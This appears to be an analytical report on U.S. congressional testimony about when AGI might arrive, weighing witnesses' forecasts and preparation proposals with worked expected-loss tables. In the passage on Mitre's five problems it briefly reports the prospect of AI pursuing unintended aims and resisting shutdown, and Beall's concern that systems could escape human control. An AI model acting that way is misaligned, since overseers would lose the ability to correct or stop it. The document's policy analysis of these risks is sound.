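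The survey Turner Lee cited is the closest either sceptic came to such an explanation. If current methods cannot lead to AGI, progress towards it should stall at some point. But the result she quoted was about methods rather than dates, and developers keep changing their methods. Hammond said the training technique behind the newest reasoning models had been public for only a year.

Kitchen's answer of "longer than five years" could mean 2030 or 2100, so even if it was right, it gave members little help in deciding what to do.

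### Whether AGI is too vague to date

Members of Congress used the term in ways that support Wang's complaint. Musk spoke of superintelligence, and within a week Khanna was calling it AGI. Mace spoke of "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" as if they were the same thing. Turner Lee wrote in her testimony that AI firms defined AGI differently and that no single benchmark for human intelligence existed. Even Altman called it "a weakly defined term" in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025.

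Altman still gave a working definition of AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. People can put rough dates on vaguely defined things. People disagree about when middle age begins, for example, but a ten-year-old is clearly decades away from it. In the same testimony, Altman recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, a range so wide that the exact definition hardly matters.

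The choice of definition matters much more for short forecasts. If AI meets the loosest definition of AGI five years before it meets the strictest, a prediction of "five to six years" could be correct under one definition and badly wrong under the other. Wang's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise dates like Musk's, but it does not show that AGI is far away.

Congress could avoid much of the vagueness of "AGI" by asking about something more specific. Amodei's July 2023 estimate of how soon AI might help people make biological weapons did not require a definition of AGI, and neither do METR's measurements. Omaar's proposed institute would have addressed the vagueness directly.

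### Whether AGI distracts from present uses and harms

Wang and Turner Lee both made this argument, but Wang wanted Congress to invest in data and testing for the military, while Turner Lee wanted privacy law, protection against discrimination and fraud, and a better-trained workforce. She wrote that the benefits of AGI were unclear, while smaller or specialised models had abundant uses. Wang had a commercial interest, since Scale AI sold the kind of data preparation he urged Congress to fund. In mid-2025 he left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab.

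At the July 2023 hearing, Khanna asked one question about AGI, and members spent most of their time on data, procurement, allies and China. The complaint that AGI distracts Congress from other dangers is stronger when members are deciding on funding or legislation, because Congress passes few technology laws and a bill about one danger can displace a bill about another.

Some measures would help whether or not the executives' dates were right. Mahmoudian wanted more spending on safety because AI was heading towards AGI, and the testing that Wang recommended for military systems would also be useful for more capable AI. Turner Lee wrote that protecting people's rights and safety would matter more as companies designed AI to act more autonomously.

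When Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked whether AI would create more jobs than it displaced, Turner Lee said that AGI would take over more of people's work if it came quickly, but that she expected AI to change jobs rather than eliminate them. Her workforce proposals depend on that expectation. She wanted AI education from early schooling through college, which would take well over a decade for a child starting school in 2025. If Hammond's date of 2029 is right, human-level AI will arrive before that child finishes primary school.

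## Witnesses who urged preparation while the date was unknown

Helen Toner of CSET and Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that the government should start preparing for AGI without waiting to learn whose predicted date was right. Toner testified on 17 September 2024 and Mitre on 25 March 2025. Neither offered a date, but both argued that AGI might come soon enough, and matter enough, to justify an early start.

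Matheny gave senators a short version of this argument in March 2023. Toner and Mitre later made it central to their testimony, which makes it easier to see which assumptions it depends on and how much preparation it can justify.

### What Toner reported and what she claimed herself

Toner helped found CSET in 2019 and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She appeared before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had heard from Altman the year before. The other witnesses were William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked at OpenAI, Google and Meta respectively.

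In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner chose to discuss AGI, which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human, because it was where she saw the widest gap between the leading AI companies and Washington. She wrote that the companies' scientists and engineers were entirely serious about building it, though outsiders often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy. Many of the people involved thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it might take as little as one to three.

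Toner was reporting other people's beliefs in both ranges. Counted from the hearing, "10 or 20 years" means 2034 or 2044, and "one to three" means late 2025 to late 2027. She cited no survey and did not say how many people held each view. She relied on her years at CSET and on OpenAI's board, and on the researchers and executives she had come to know. That experience is good evidence that such views exist inside the companies, but weak evidence of how common they are.

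Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024, gave her some first-hand support. He told the senators that AGI in as little as three years was plausible. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, he also put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and said he thought many people at OpenAI talked about similar things.

Toner's claim about timing was much weaker than either range. She wrote that even if the shortest estimates were wrong, people should see human-level AI in the next decade or two as "a real possibility" that called for significant preparation immediately. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2044 at either 15% or 90% could agree with that. Her wording is close to that of a paper she quoted in a footnote, in which Yoshua Bengio and other researchers asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform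 people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

Toner made this claim in her written testimony but left it out of her spoken statement. There she gave the insiders' two ranges, described the dangers they feared, and said she did not know how long there was to prepare for AI smarter than people. When the chairman, Senator Blumenthal, invited the witnesses at the end of the hearing to predict when AI would be as smart as people, the other three spoke and Toner did not.

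Toner also separated other people's hopes from her own view when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked her about AI agents, systems that act without a person directing each step. Toner said existing agents were pretty basic, but that researchers were very optimistic about them. As an example of what they hoped for, she described Mustafa Suleyman's idea of an AI that is given about $100,000 and makes a million dollars by running a business. She did not say whether or when she expected such a system.

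Toner also tried to answer the objection that AGI is too vague to discuss, which Wang had raised before a House subcommittee in 2023. She wrote that policymakers did not need a perfect definition, but did need to notice that companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do more and more of the tasks once thought to require humans, and that the effort seemed to be working. This is a good answer for a disclosure rule, which can apply to any large developer whatever its product is called, but the time ranges still depend on the definition. Mitchell, who testified at the same hearing as Toner, said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system.

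### From not knowing the date to disclosure rules

Toner doubted anyone's date for AGI mainly because researchers had no agreed scientific method for measuring how fast AI was approaching it. They also had none for comparing the abilities of different models or assessing their risks. Experts disagreed wildly about what to expect, and there was no "high-quality, neutral methodology" for deciding between them. If she was right, better witnesses could not have given senators a reliable date.

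She then argued that waiting for the science to improve would itself have consequences. Companies often said it was too early to regulate because the science of making AI safe was so young, yet they kept building more capable systems, which already affected hundreds of millions of people. She called their safety methods "bandaids" that were unlikely to keep working as the systems got smarter. Competition also pushed companies to set a launch date first and then do whatever safety work they could before it.

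Her proposals followed from this:

- Developers of high-stakes systems would have to disclose their training data, test results, risk management, internal use of their models and any real-world incidents.
- Independent auditors, whom a federal body could license, would check what the companies said.
- Federal agencies would pay for research into how to measure AI and make it safe.
- Employees who reported dangers would get legal protection even if their company had broken no law.
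- The government would hire more technical experts, and the law would say more clearly who is liable when AI causes harm.

Of the proposals, measurement research and disclosure address the unknown date most directly, because they could reduce the uncertainty. Audits and whistleblower protection would make the disclosures easier to believe. Liability rules would give companies a reason to be careful regardless of when AGI arrived, though they would not help anyone forecast it.

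Toner wanted these measures to prepare the government for stricter oversight later, "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". She pointed to "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted voluntary versions. A law of this kind would not require a forecast, because the stricter rules would begin when tests showed that a model had the dangerous ability.

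If-then rules need good tests, and Toner had just said that the tests were immature. Alstott's 2023 computing threshold avoided this problem by using a cruder measure. Toner's proposal is better targeted but harder to carry out. She proposed funding the measurement research, which is reasonable, but the research might not be finished before the systems are ready.

Harris argued that the date of AGI's arrival might not matter to Congress. He had worked on bias, faked videos and elections rather than AGI. At conferences run by Stuart Russell's laboratory, he met hundreds of computer scientists who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. He found that they wanted almost the same policies as he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels showing where content came from.

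That is evidence that people with very different worries can support the same bill. But licensing AI developers is much more restrictive than making them publish test results, and Toner's list did not include it. People who expect AGI in fifty years would have little trouble accepting her list, but they might well think licensing was premature.

### Toner's answer to Senator Hawley

Senator Josh Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, but said they might well be wrong, in which case she was "somewhat less concerned".

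Congress could require disclosure without knowing when AGI would arrive, but Toner could not judge whether a company's safety work was adequate without some idea of how soon dangerous systems would arrive. Congress faces both kinds of decision. A vote on whether to hold back a particular model, for example, is much closer to Hawley's question than to a vote on disclosure.

This answer was also the closest she came that day to judging the insiders' dates. She said the most aggressive predictions might well be wrong, which distanced her from the one-to-three-year range she had relayed in her opening statement. She did not say how likely they were to be wrong, and "somewhat" suggests that a longer timeline would have removed only part of her concern.

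### Toner's House testimony in May 2025

When Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May 2025, she relayed shorter timelines than before. The hearing was about protecting AI companies' trade secrets from China. In the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), she says the chief executives of the leading companies claim they will reach AGI, or even superintelligence, within two to five years, which meant between 2027 and 2030.

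Her written statement, which CSET published, is more precise. In it, she applies the two-to-five-year range to AGI alone and says the companies plan to pursue superintelligence afterwards. She defines AGI as AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. This is a higher bar than the "roughly as smart as a human" of 2024, yet her timeline is shorter.

This does not show that anyone had changed their mind, because in 2024 Toner was describing scientists and engineers, and in 2025 she was quoting chief executives, who have more to gain from predicting success. She addressed that possible bias by telling the subcommittee that the claim was "not just marketing hype" and that many top researchers agreed. In doing so she was herself asserting that the belief was sincere and widespread, but she did not say it was correct.

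Toner's written statement let members check the source of her "two to five years" range, which her Senate testimony had not. A footnote quotes Amodei as saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely in 2026 or 2027, Altman as expecting AGI during the president's term, which ends in January 2029, and Hassabis as saying it was probably three to five years away. Hassabis also gave an estimate of five to ten years that spring. If Toner had used that estimate instead, her range would not have covered all three forecasts.

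She then repeated her Senate argument. Even if two to five years was too optimistic, she said, Congress should act because human-level AI was possible "anytime in the foreseeable future." This time she gave no time frame of her own, not even one as broad as a decade or two.

Nick Andersen, a cybersecurity executive, also gave a range of two to five years, but as the time the country had to close its most dangerous security gaps. He was talking about theft by China and gave no view on when AGI would arrive.

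At the House hearing, Toner had to defend her claim that her measures were light. The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, opened by warning that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets in the name of transparency would discourage innovation and help foreign rivals. Toner replied that transparency and the protection of trade secrets hardly conflicted. She said companies most needed to hide their models, research ideas and training data, while the public most needed to know how the models did in tests, what goals companies trained them to pursue and how companies managed risk. She added that a company could give the more sensitive results to the government alone, or show them to an auditor working in its offices under a confidentiality agreement.

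However, she had narrowed her request since 2024, when she wanted training data disclosed. When Representative Jamie Raskin listed it among her requests, she said she would not necessarily ask for it. She also told Representative Thomas Massie that security cooperation between the companies and the government should most likely stay voluntary.

Two other witnesses gave reasons to think disclosure would still burden companies. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS worried that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of research. John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, said many transparency rules would involve trade secrets, although Congress could generally write rules that avoided them, depending on the industry. Neither they nor Toner estimated how large the burden would be.

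In April 2026, Toner adapted her earlier statement for *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), repeating the two-to-five-year sentence with the same three quotations under it. Counted from the new hearing, the range ran from 2028 to 2031, about a year later than before. Amodei's quotation no longer fit this range because it now pointed to a time less than two years away. Toner's argument for preparing did not change, because it had never depended on the range.

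In the 2026 statement, Toner argued more fully that companies should report how far they were using AI to automate their own research. Many researchers and executives believe that such automation could start a feedback loop in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and she did not want that to happen in secret. Congress would have reason to expect AGI sooner if the reports showed research speeding up sharply, and could relax a bit if they showed little effect.

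### Jim Mitre's five problems

Mitre directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. He spoke to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. Matheny had testified there two years earlier, but AGI did not come up. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) defined AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which includes superintelligence.

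In two sentences, Mitre argued that the pace of progress towards AGI was uncertain and "hotly debated", but that AGI was "plausible" and its consequences so profound that national security officials should take it seriously and plan for it. He cited no forecast or survey of researchers, and his only source for the debate was an October 2024 article in *The Atlantic*. Toner had at least told senators roughly who believed what, but Mitre did not tell them whether "plausible" meant a 5% or a 50% chance, or by what date.

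Instead of giving a forecast, he asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced in the next few years that its new model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Most estimates put the number of professional programmers worldwide between about 25 million and 50 million, so the top 1% are a few hundred thousand people. The model would at least double the supply of such talent overnight, and one company would control all of the increase.

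Programmers of that quality can find weaknesses in software, which attackers exploit and defenders repair. Mitre said the model could seriously disrupt the balance between attackers and defenders, but did not say which side would gain. The hypothetical does not require AGI, since a system could be superb at programming and poor at much else. That makes it easier to believe, but it also means that such a system would not prove AGI had arrived. Mitre used the phrase "in the next few years" in a question and did not predict that the system would be built in that time.

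He then described five problems that AGI could cause:

- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as the ability to find and exploit so many holes in an enemy's cyber defences that the enemy could not strike back in kind.
- Systemic shifts in power. AGI might change what makes a military strong, for example whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, and whether large numbers beat precision. Mitre said history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to invent it.
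- Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as destructive malware.
- Artificial entities. AGI might act independently enough to count as a player in world affairs. It could pursue aims its makers never intended, and in the extreme case resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability. Countries and companies racing to build AGI might misjudge one another and stumble into a conflict, as people feared during the Cold War.

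The list is useful because planners can check a strategy against each item, as Mitre suggested the Defense Department do with the National Defense Strategy it was about to write. It is weaker as evidence, partly because he cited Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony for the danger that AGI might resist being turned off. On that point, senators were to some extent hearing an earlier witness again. Mitre was more careful about amateurs in his written statement, where he noted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, a point he left out at the hearing.

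The problems also depend on AGI's date to different degrees. A wonder weapon requires a system of extraordinary ability, but an amateur might get dangerous help from a system well short of AGI. Instability could arise even if AGI is never built because, as Mitre wrote, countries' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology. If Chinese leaders thought an American company was a year away from a decisive weapon, they might act on that belief whether or not it was true. The executives' predictions can add to the danger even when they are wrong, so governments have good reason to assess them independently. RAND returned to this problem in September 2025 with a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, in a series Mitre helped edit.

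Mitre asked for less than Toner did. When Senator Rounds asked how to keep developing AI without losing sight of its dangers, Mitre recommended three steps, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). He said officials should understand the current technology, because private companies were building it and might surprise them. He also said the armed forces should experiment with it, and the government should plan for contingencies such as losing control of an AI system or finding that China had got ahead.

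He also wanted tests of what each new model could do in cyberattacks and in helping amateurs design biological weapons, since developers release models with "no user manual". He deferred to the government on whether regulation should follow if the tests revealed a danger. Toner thought Congress already knew enough to legislate, at least on disclosure. Both started from the fact that the government was not building the technology itself. In April 2026, Toner called the mismatch between AI's strategic importance and the government's small part in developing it "truly unprecedented", according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP* (2026).

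Rounds asked what the Defense Department could do to make better use of private companies. Mitre said the department was not doing enough to anticipate where AI would be in a couple of years. How well it understood the abilities that might emerge "in the next 2, 3, 4, 5 years, I don't know", he said. The remark shows that he thought the next five years worth planning for. It could be mistaken for a timeline for AGI, but "I don't know" referred to how well the department understood the coming technology.

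### A worked example

Toner and Mitre both argued from expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A small chance of a very large loss can justify spending money now. Neither gave numbers, so the ones in this example are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose AGI would cost the United States $500 billion if it arrived within five years and the government had done nothing to prepare, and that if it arrived later there would still be time to prepare. Congress could choose a cheap package of disclosure rules, audits, research and contingency plans, which would cost $2 billion and prevent 10% of the loss. Or it could choose a more expensive package, such as a licensing agency with the power to hold models back, which would cost $40 billion, including the value of delayed products, and prevent half of the loss.

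If the probability of early arrival is 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.10 × $500 billion, or $50 billion. The cheap package costs $2 billion and leaves $450 billion at risk, so its expected total is $2 billion plus 0.10 × $450 billion, or $47 billion. The costly package costs $40 billion and leaves $250 billion at risk, so its expected total is $40 billion plus 0.10 × $250 billion, or $65 billion. The table shows the totals for other probabilities.

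| Probability of AGI within five years | Do nothing | Cheap package | Costly package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | $42.5 billion |
| 4% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $47 billion | $65 billion |
| 30% | $150 billion | $137 billion | $115 billion |
| 50% | $250 billion | $227 billion | $165 billion |

With these numbers, the cheap package is worth buying if the probability is above 4%. A legislator who believes it is 5% and one who believes it is 50% would both prefer that package to doing nothing, which is Toner and Mitre's main point. Above 19%, the costly package is the best of the three options. To choose between the two packages, Congress would need to know whether the probability is closer to 10% or 30%, and neither witness was willing to say.

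The example also shows why Toner cared so much about measurement. Suppose the 10% is an average over a one-in-five chance that the true probability is 30% and a four-in-five chance that it is 5%. If Congress could learn from better tests which probability was correct, it would buy the costly package in the first case and the cheap one in the second. The average expected loss would then be $42.6 billion instead of $47 billion, so the knowledge would be worth up to $4.4 billion. It would be worth much less if the results came too late for the costly package to work.

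The weakest assumption is that the cheap package prevents 10% of the loss. If it prevented only 1%, it would not be worth buying until the probability passed 40%. Publishing test results helps only if somebody acts on them, and neither Toner nor Mitre offered evidence of how often that happens.

### Whether "plausible" is enough

A critic can fairly say that if a risk only has to be "plausible", we could justify preparing for almost anything. If the possible loss in the example is $500 trillion instead of $500 billion, even the costly package becomes the best choice once the chance of early AGI passes about one in 5,000. Toner told the senators that many people inside the companies thought success could, at worst, lead to human extinction, and it is hard to put any limit on that loss. When the possible loss is big enough, preparing is the best choice even at a very low probability, so evidence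 about the date hardly matters.

The same reasoning would apply to asteroids, engineered plagues and the collider black hole that Omaar brought up in 2023, and no government can prepare fully for all of them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop summary, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, but a defence planner with a fixed budget still has to decide which to plan for first.

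Preparing can also do harm. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that reducing one of his five risks could make another worse, according to NSI's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a country that hurries to get a wonder weapon first gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. If a measure makes a disaster more likely, a larger possible loss strengthens the case against it.

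The best reply is that AGI is plausible in a stronger sense than a black hole at the collider was. Toner gave senators reasons to worry about AGI beyond the fact that nobody could rule it out: more than ten years of steady progress, the billions of dollars and thousands of researchers behind the effort, and the expectation of many of the people doing the work that they would succeed. These reasons don't establish a date, but they make a probability of 5% or 10% over a decade or two hard to dismiss. Someone who wants to ignore AGI has to explain why the effort will fail, not just doubt the shortest timelines.

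The reply also depends on what the witnesses proposed. Most of their proposals would cost little, Congress could reverse them, and they would be useful even if AGI never came. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks are useful for existing models, as are whistleblower protections. If-then rules would delay the heavier requirements until a model had been shown to be dangerous. This answers the critic fairly well for disclosure, audits and contingency plans. It does not support a licensing agency or a halt to development, and anyone who wants those has to argue that AGI is likely soon, or that the loss would be so great that even a small chance of it justifies them.

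Neither witness gave Congress a reason to stop preparing. Toner said what should lead to more oversight, but not what results should lead to less, and because the argument for preparation names no date, it can't be proved wrong when a date passes. Congress could address this by writing disclosure rules that expire after, say, five years unless members review what the companies have disclosed and vote to renew the rules.

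## Witnesses who accepted dates within a few years

Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House Oversight subcommittee on 17 September 2025 that he leaned towards 2029 for human-level AI. Toner and Mitre had avoided naming a year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, also told House committees in 2025 that very advanced AI might be years away, but they relied mostly on what other people in the industry believed. Yll Bajraktari and Thomas Mahnken, who both ran think tanks and testified in June 2025, argued for urgency on other grounds.

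### Samuel Hammond's date of 2029

The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington. In its memo for the subcommittee's hearing, the House Oversight Committee said members would explore potential futures "as predicted by experts in the field".

Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, asked Hammond how soon the singularity would come. Hammond said the word could loosely mean a point beyond which nobody can predict anything or, in the technological sense, AI building its own successors. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he thought AI would cross something like the technological threshold "this decade".

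Mace then asked what it would take to get there. Hammond said that as a boy he had read a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029. He said current trend lines suggested that Kurzweil had been "dead on", and added, "I tend to lean toward that as a date." He gave no probability or range, so members could not tell how much more likely he thought 2029 was than, for example, 2035.

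Mace asked about AI that creates AI, and Hammond answered the slightly different question of when human-level AI would arrive. Kurzweil has long put the two 16 years apart, with human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Hammond seems to expect them close together, since an AI as good as a human researcher could work on its own successor. He may be right, but Kurzweil's forecast does not support that view.

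Hammond gave numbers for only one trend line, METR's, in which task lengths double every four to seven months. He did not mention at the hearing that METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. He extended the trend only as far as a full working day. The table extends it further, starting from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes on the date of the hearing and counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

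| Length of task | Date reached if the length doubles every four months | Date reached if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working day | April 2026 | October 2026 |
| One working month | October 2027 | April 2029 |
| One working year | December 2028 | May 2031 |
| Ten working years | January 2030 | May 2033 |

The trend is compatible with 2029, but also with 2027 and 2033, depending on how long a task an AI must complete to count as human-level. That threshold cannot be determined from METR's data. Many people do valuable work without ever finishing a year-long project alone, and much of what a good employee does, such as noticing that a project is a bad idea, isn't a task of any particular length.

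Hammond also made shorter-term predictions. He called it plausible that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025, then three and a half months away. He thought fully autonomous laboratories that could discover new materials and energy sources were a year or two away.

He was more cautious about physical work, saying robots were "many years away" from beating people at every physical task because developers had so little good training data for them. He had described the leading companies' goal as AI that outperforms humans in every domain. By his own account, 2029 is too early for that, so his date makes sense only for mental work, or perhaps only for the work of building AI.

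His account of how AI would get there was not entirely consistent either. He told Mace that there would be no dramatic threshold, because AI was on a continuous exponential curve. But in his opening statement he had said that once AI did AI research better than the best people, we should expect at least a "discontinuous leap" in the power of the leading models. Congress would get some warning from a steady curve but might get very little from a leap.

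Some of his advice followed from the near date. He supported nuclear power but did not expect new reactors before the 2030s, so he thought natural gas would have to supply the new data centres in the short run. He wanted the government to watch the most advanced systems in real time, so that it would not be "the last one to know". He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, partly to give the United States time to rebuild its heavy industry. He reasoned that factories and practical know-how would stay scarce once AI made mental work cheap, and that China had more of both.

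Hammond said he was relatively optimistic about jobs in the short run, because the white-collar workers most at risk were adaptable and data centres needed electricians and builders. But if human-level AI arrives in 2029, the short run is only about four years. When another member asked about the workforce, Hammond wondered what it would look like "when AIs can do everything".

The date was Hammond's own. His employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, summarised his testimony in its *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* as a warning about rapid advances and the need to act quickly, and left out the year.

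### Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit think tank concerned mainly with technological competition with China, and he testified as its chair. He had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny also served. He also invests in technology companies, and it is not always clear whether he is speaking as an industry insider, an investor or a policy analyst.

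Schmidt gave no forecast of AGI in his opening remarks to Mace's subcommittee on 8 March 2023, the same day Matheny told senators he did not know how likely it was. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), Schmidt said that in 50 years he had never seen anything happen as fast as the latest round of AI. He invited members to imagine living among "nonhuman intelligences" 10, 20 or 30 years on, then called it a topic for another day. He did not say that such machines would take that long to arrive.

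The prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2023), gives no date for AGI either. ChatGPT wrote about half of it, after Schmidt asked for an opening statement in his voice. He found the result mostly accurate and "remarkably convincing". It demonstrated what AI could already do, and he left members to judge where that might lead.

On 9 April 2025, Schmidt told the full House Energy and Commerce Committee, at a hearing on AI's demand for electricity, that the AI revolution was "underhyped". According to the committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he said of human-level intelligence, "Some people think it is within 3 to 4 years", which meant 2028 or 2029. He said superintelligence would come afterwards and added, "We believe, as an industry, that this could occur within a decade", or by 2035.

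In the first sentence, Schmidt reported a date that other people had given, as Toner had done before the Senate. He didn't say who they were or whether he agreed with them. In the second, he included himself as a member of the industry, although the chairman had just introduced him as the chair of a think tank. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) attributed the ten-year estimate simply to Schmidt, so its readers did not learn that he had offered it as the industry's view.

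A few minutes later, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, asked Schmidt what Europe had done wrong. Schmidt turned to the danger of China reaching superintelligence first and said, "All of us will be alive when this occurs." For most people that is a looser deadline than a decade, but he now said that superintelligence would arrive, whereas earlier he had said that it could.

Schmidt (2025) was more careful in the statement he submitted for the same hearing, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He defined AGI as AI with human-level cognitive abilities and said that its exact arrival was difficult to predict but that policymakers must not wait, which is also Toner and Mitre's argument. A member who read only the statement would have grouped Schmidt with the witnesses who urged preparation without a date, because he gave the "3 to 4 years" estimate in his spoken testimony.

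Schmidt said the estimate he found most likely was that data centres would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, which together equal the output of about 96 average American nuclear plants. He said new transmission lines took 18 years on average, and he asked Congress to override the rules that slowed them down. The country could accept that wait if superintelligence were forty years away, but it is far too long if superintelligence could come within ten years and whoever gets it first changes the global balance of power.

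Schmidt had a financial interest in the answer and disclosed part of it. He told the committee that he was investing in fusion, then said that fusion would not arrive soon enough to help. He also spoke of "our industry" and what "we need from you", as a company witness would. His knowledge of the industry makes him a good source on what its leaders expect but less useful as an independent check on them.

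Bajraktari, SCSP's president, testified to the full House Oversight Committee two months later, on 5 June 2025. His opening statement, in the committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention AGI. He said his one point was that a country's future advantage would depend less on who had the best models than on who built the infrastructure and used AI most widely. He compared AI to electricity at the start of the twentieth century.

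Bajraktari's advice is hard to reconcile with what Schmidt, his organisation's founder, had said in April. Schmidt thought it crucial for America to reach superintelligence first because of what a rival might do with it. If he is right, having the best model could matter enormously, and a country that was merely good at using last year's AI might be in serious trouble. Bajraktari's advice suits a long competition in which AI spreads gradually through offices, factories and armies.

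Both men still wanted the same main institution, a technology competitiveness council in the White House. The national security commission had proposed one in 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that the case for it never depended on AGI being near. Bajraktari also wanted Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion "over time", and to make it easier for agencies to buy AI products. These proposals are sensible enough if AGI is far off, but if it is three or four years away, increasing the funding "over time" may be too slow.

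### Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken on 25 June 2025

Beall and Mahnken appeared together before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Only Mahnken worked for a think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, which studies defence strategy and spending. Beall was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and had co-founded Gladstone AI, a company that works on the security of advanced models.

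Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of a superintelligence no matter who built it. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he said that nobody knew when capabilities like AGI might arrive, but that he was hearing about a "San Francisco consensus" that they might arrive sooner than anyone was prepared for.

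Schmidt had helped popularise that phrase in the spring of 2025 as a name for the belief, common among people who work on AI around San Francisco, that AGI is only a few years off. Beall was therefore passing on a view that the committee could have heard directly from the industry. Calling it a consensus also made it sound more widely shared than it was, because many researchers elsewhere disagreed.

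Beall was more definite later in the hearing. Asked about international rules for AI, he called superintelligence a theoretical technology that "could come about in the next several years", and said it might be as far above people as people are above snails. By most accounts AGI would come first, so his answer implies that AGI could also arrive within several years. He gave no evidence or odds for this timeline.

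He proposed a classified government programme to test how likely advanced systems were to escape human control or serve as weapons, so that Congress would have data. He drew a red line at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, which is close to Hammond's technological singularity. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he thought the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China about limiting the danger, while still competing hard on everything else.

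Mahnken gave no date for AGI at the hearing. He said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop, how widely people would adopt it and what would follow. He expected competition with China to shape global politics for years and decades. When a member asked which mistakes Congress might make in "the AGI world", Mahnken warned against leaving everything to the free market and against regulating too much, but said nothing about AGI itself.

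He therefore belongs with the analysts who warned about AI without dating AGI, although he sat beside people who accepted near dates. He mainly worried that AI could lead Chinese commanders to start a war they would not win. He said they tend to treat war as a science with a correct answer, and might wrongly believe that AI had found it. This could happen without AGI, if they trusted ordinary AI too much.

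### The argument from checkable work

Hammond and Schmidt gave similar reasons for expecting rapid progress, and together their testimony makes a stronger case for AGI arriving soon than either does alone. The case starts with how developers train language models, first to predict text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Hammond said this could in principle produce superhuman agents in any domain where success can be measured objectively, and that maths and software engineering were just "the low-hanging fruit".

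Schmidt's written statement explains why mathematics and programming come first. A biologist has to test an idea with an experiment, which may take months, but a computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program on its own. An AI could therefore set itself problems, check its answers and learn from the correct ones, without waiting for people to write more training data. Schmidt called such a system "scale-free" because it would need only electricity to keep improving.

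Hammond then turned to AI research, much of which is programming. He said the AI labs already joked that their engineers no longer coded and just kicked the AI to fix the bugs. He also cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes algorithms and had improved on a mathematical result that had stood for decades. In this argument, if AI gets better at AI research than the best people, it will speed up its own progress. AI therefore only has to match people at building AI by 2029, because it can then work on whatever it is still bad at.

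This is a serious argument, and much of it does not depend on anyone's forecast. Its weak point is the move from programming to research. A computer can check a proof easily, but researchers often have to train a large model with a new method to learn whether it works, which takes a lot of time and computing power. In that respect, AI research is more like biology than mathematics, to use Schmidt's examples. Hammond conceded that even fully automated research might have to wait for chips, data and energy.

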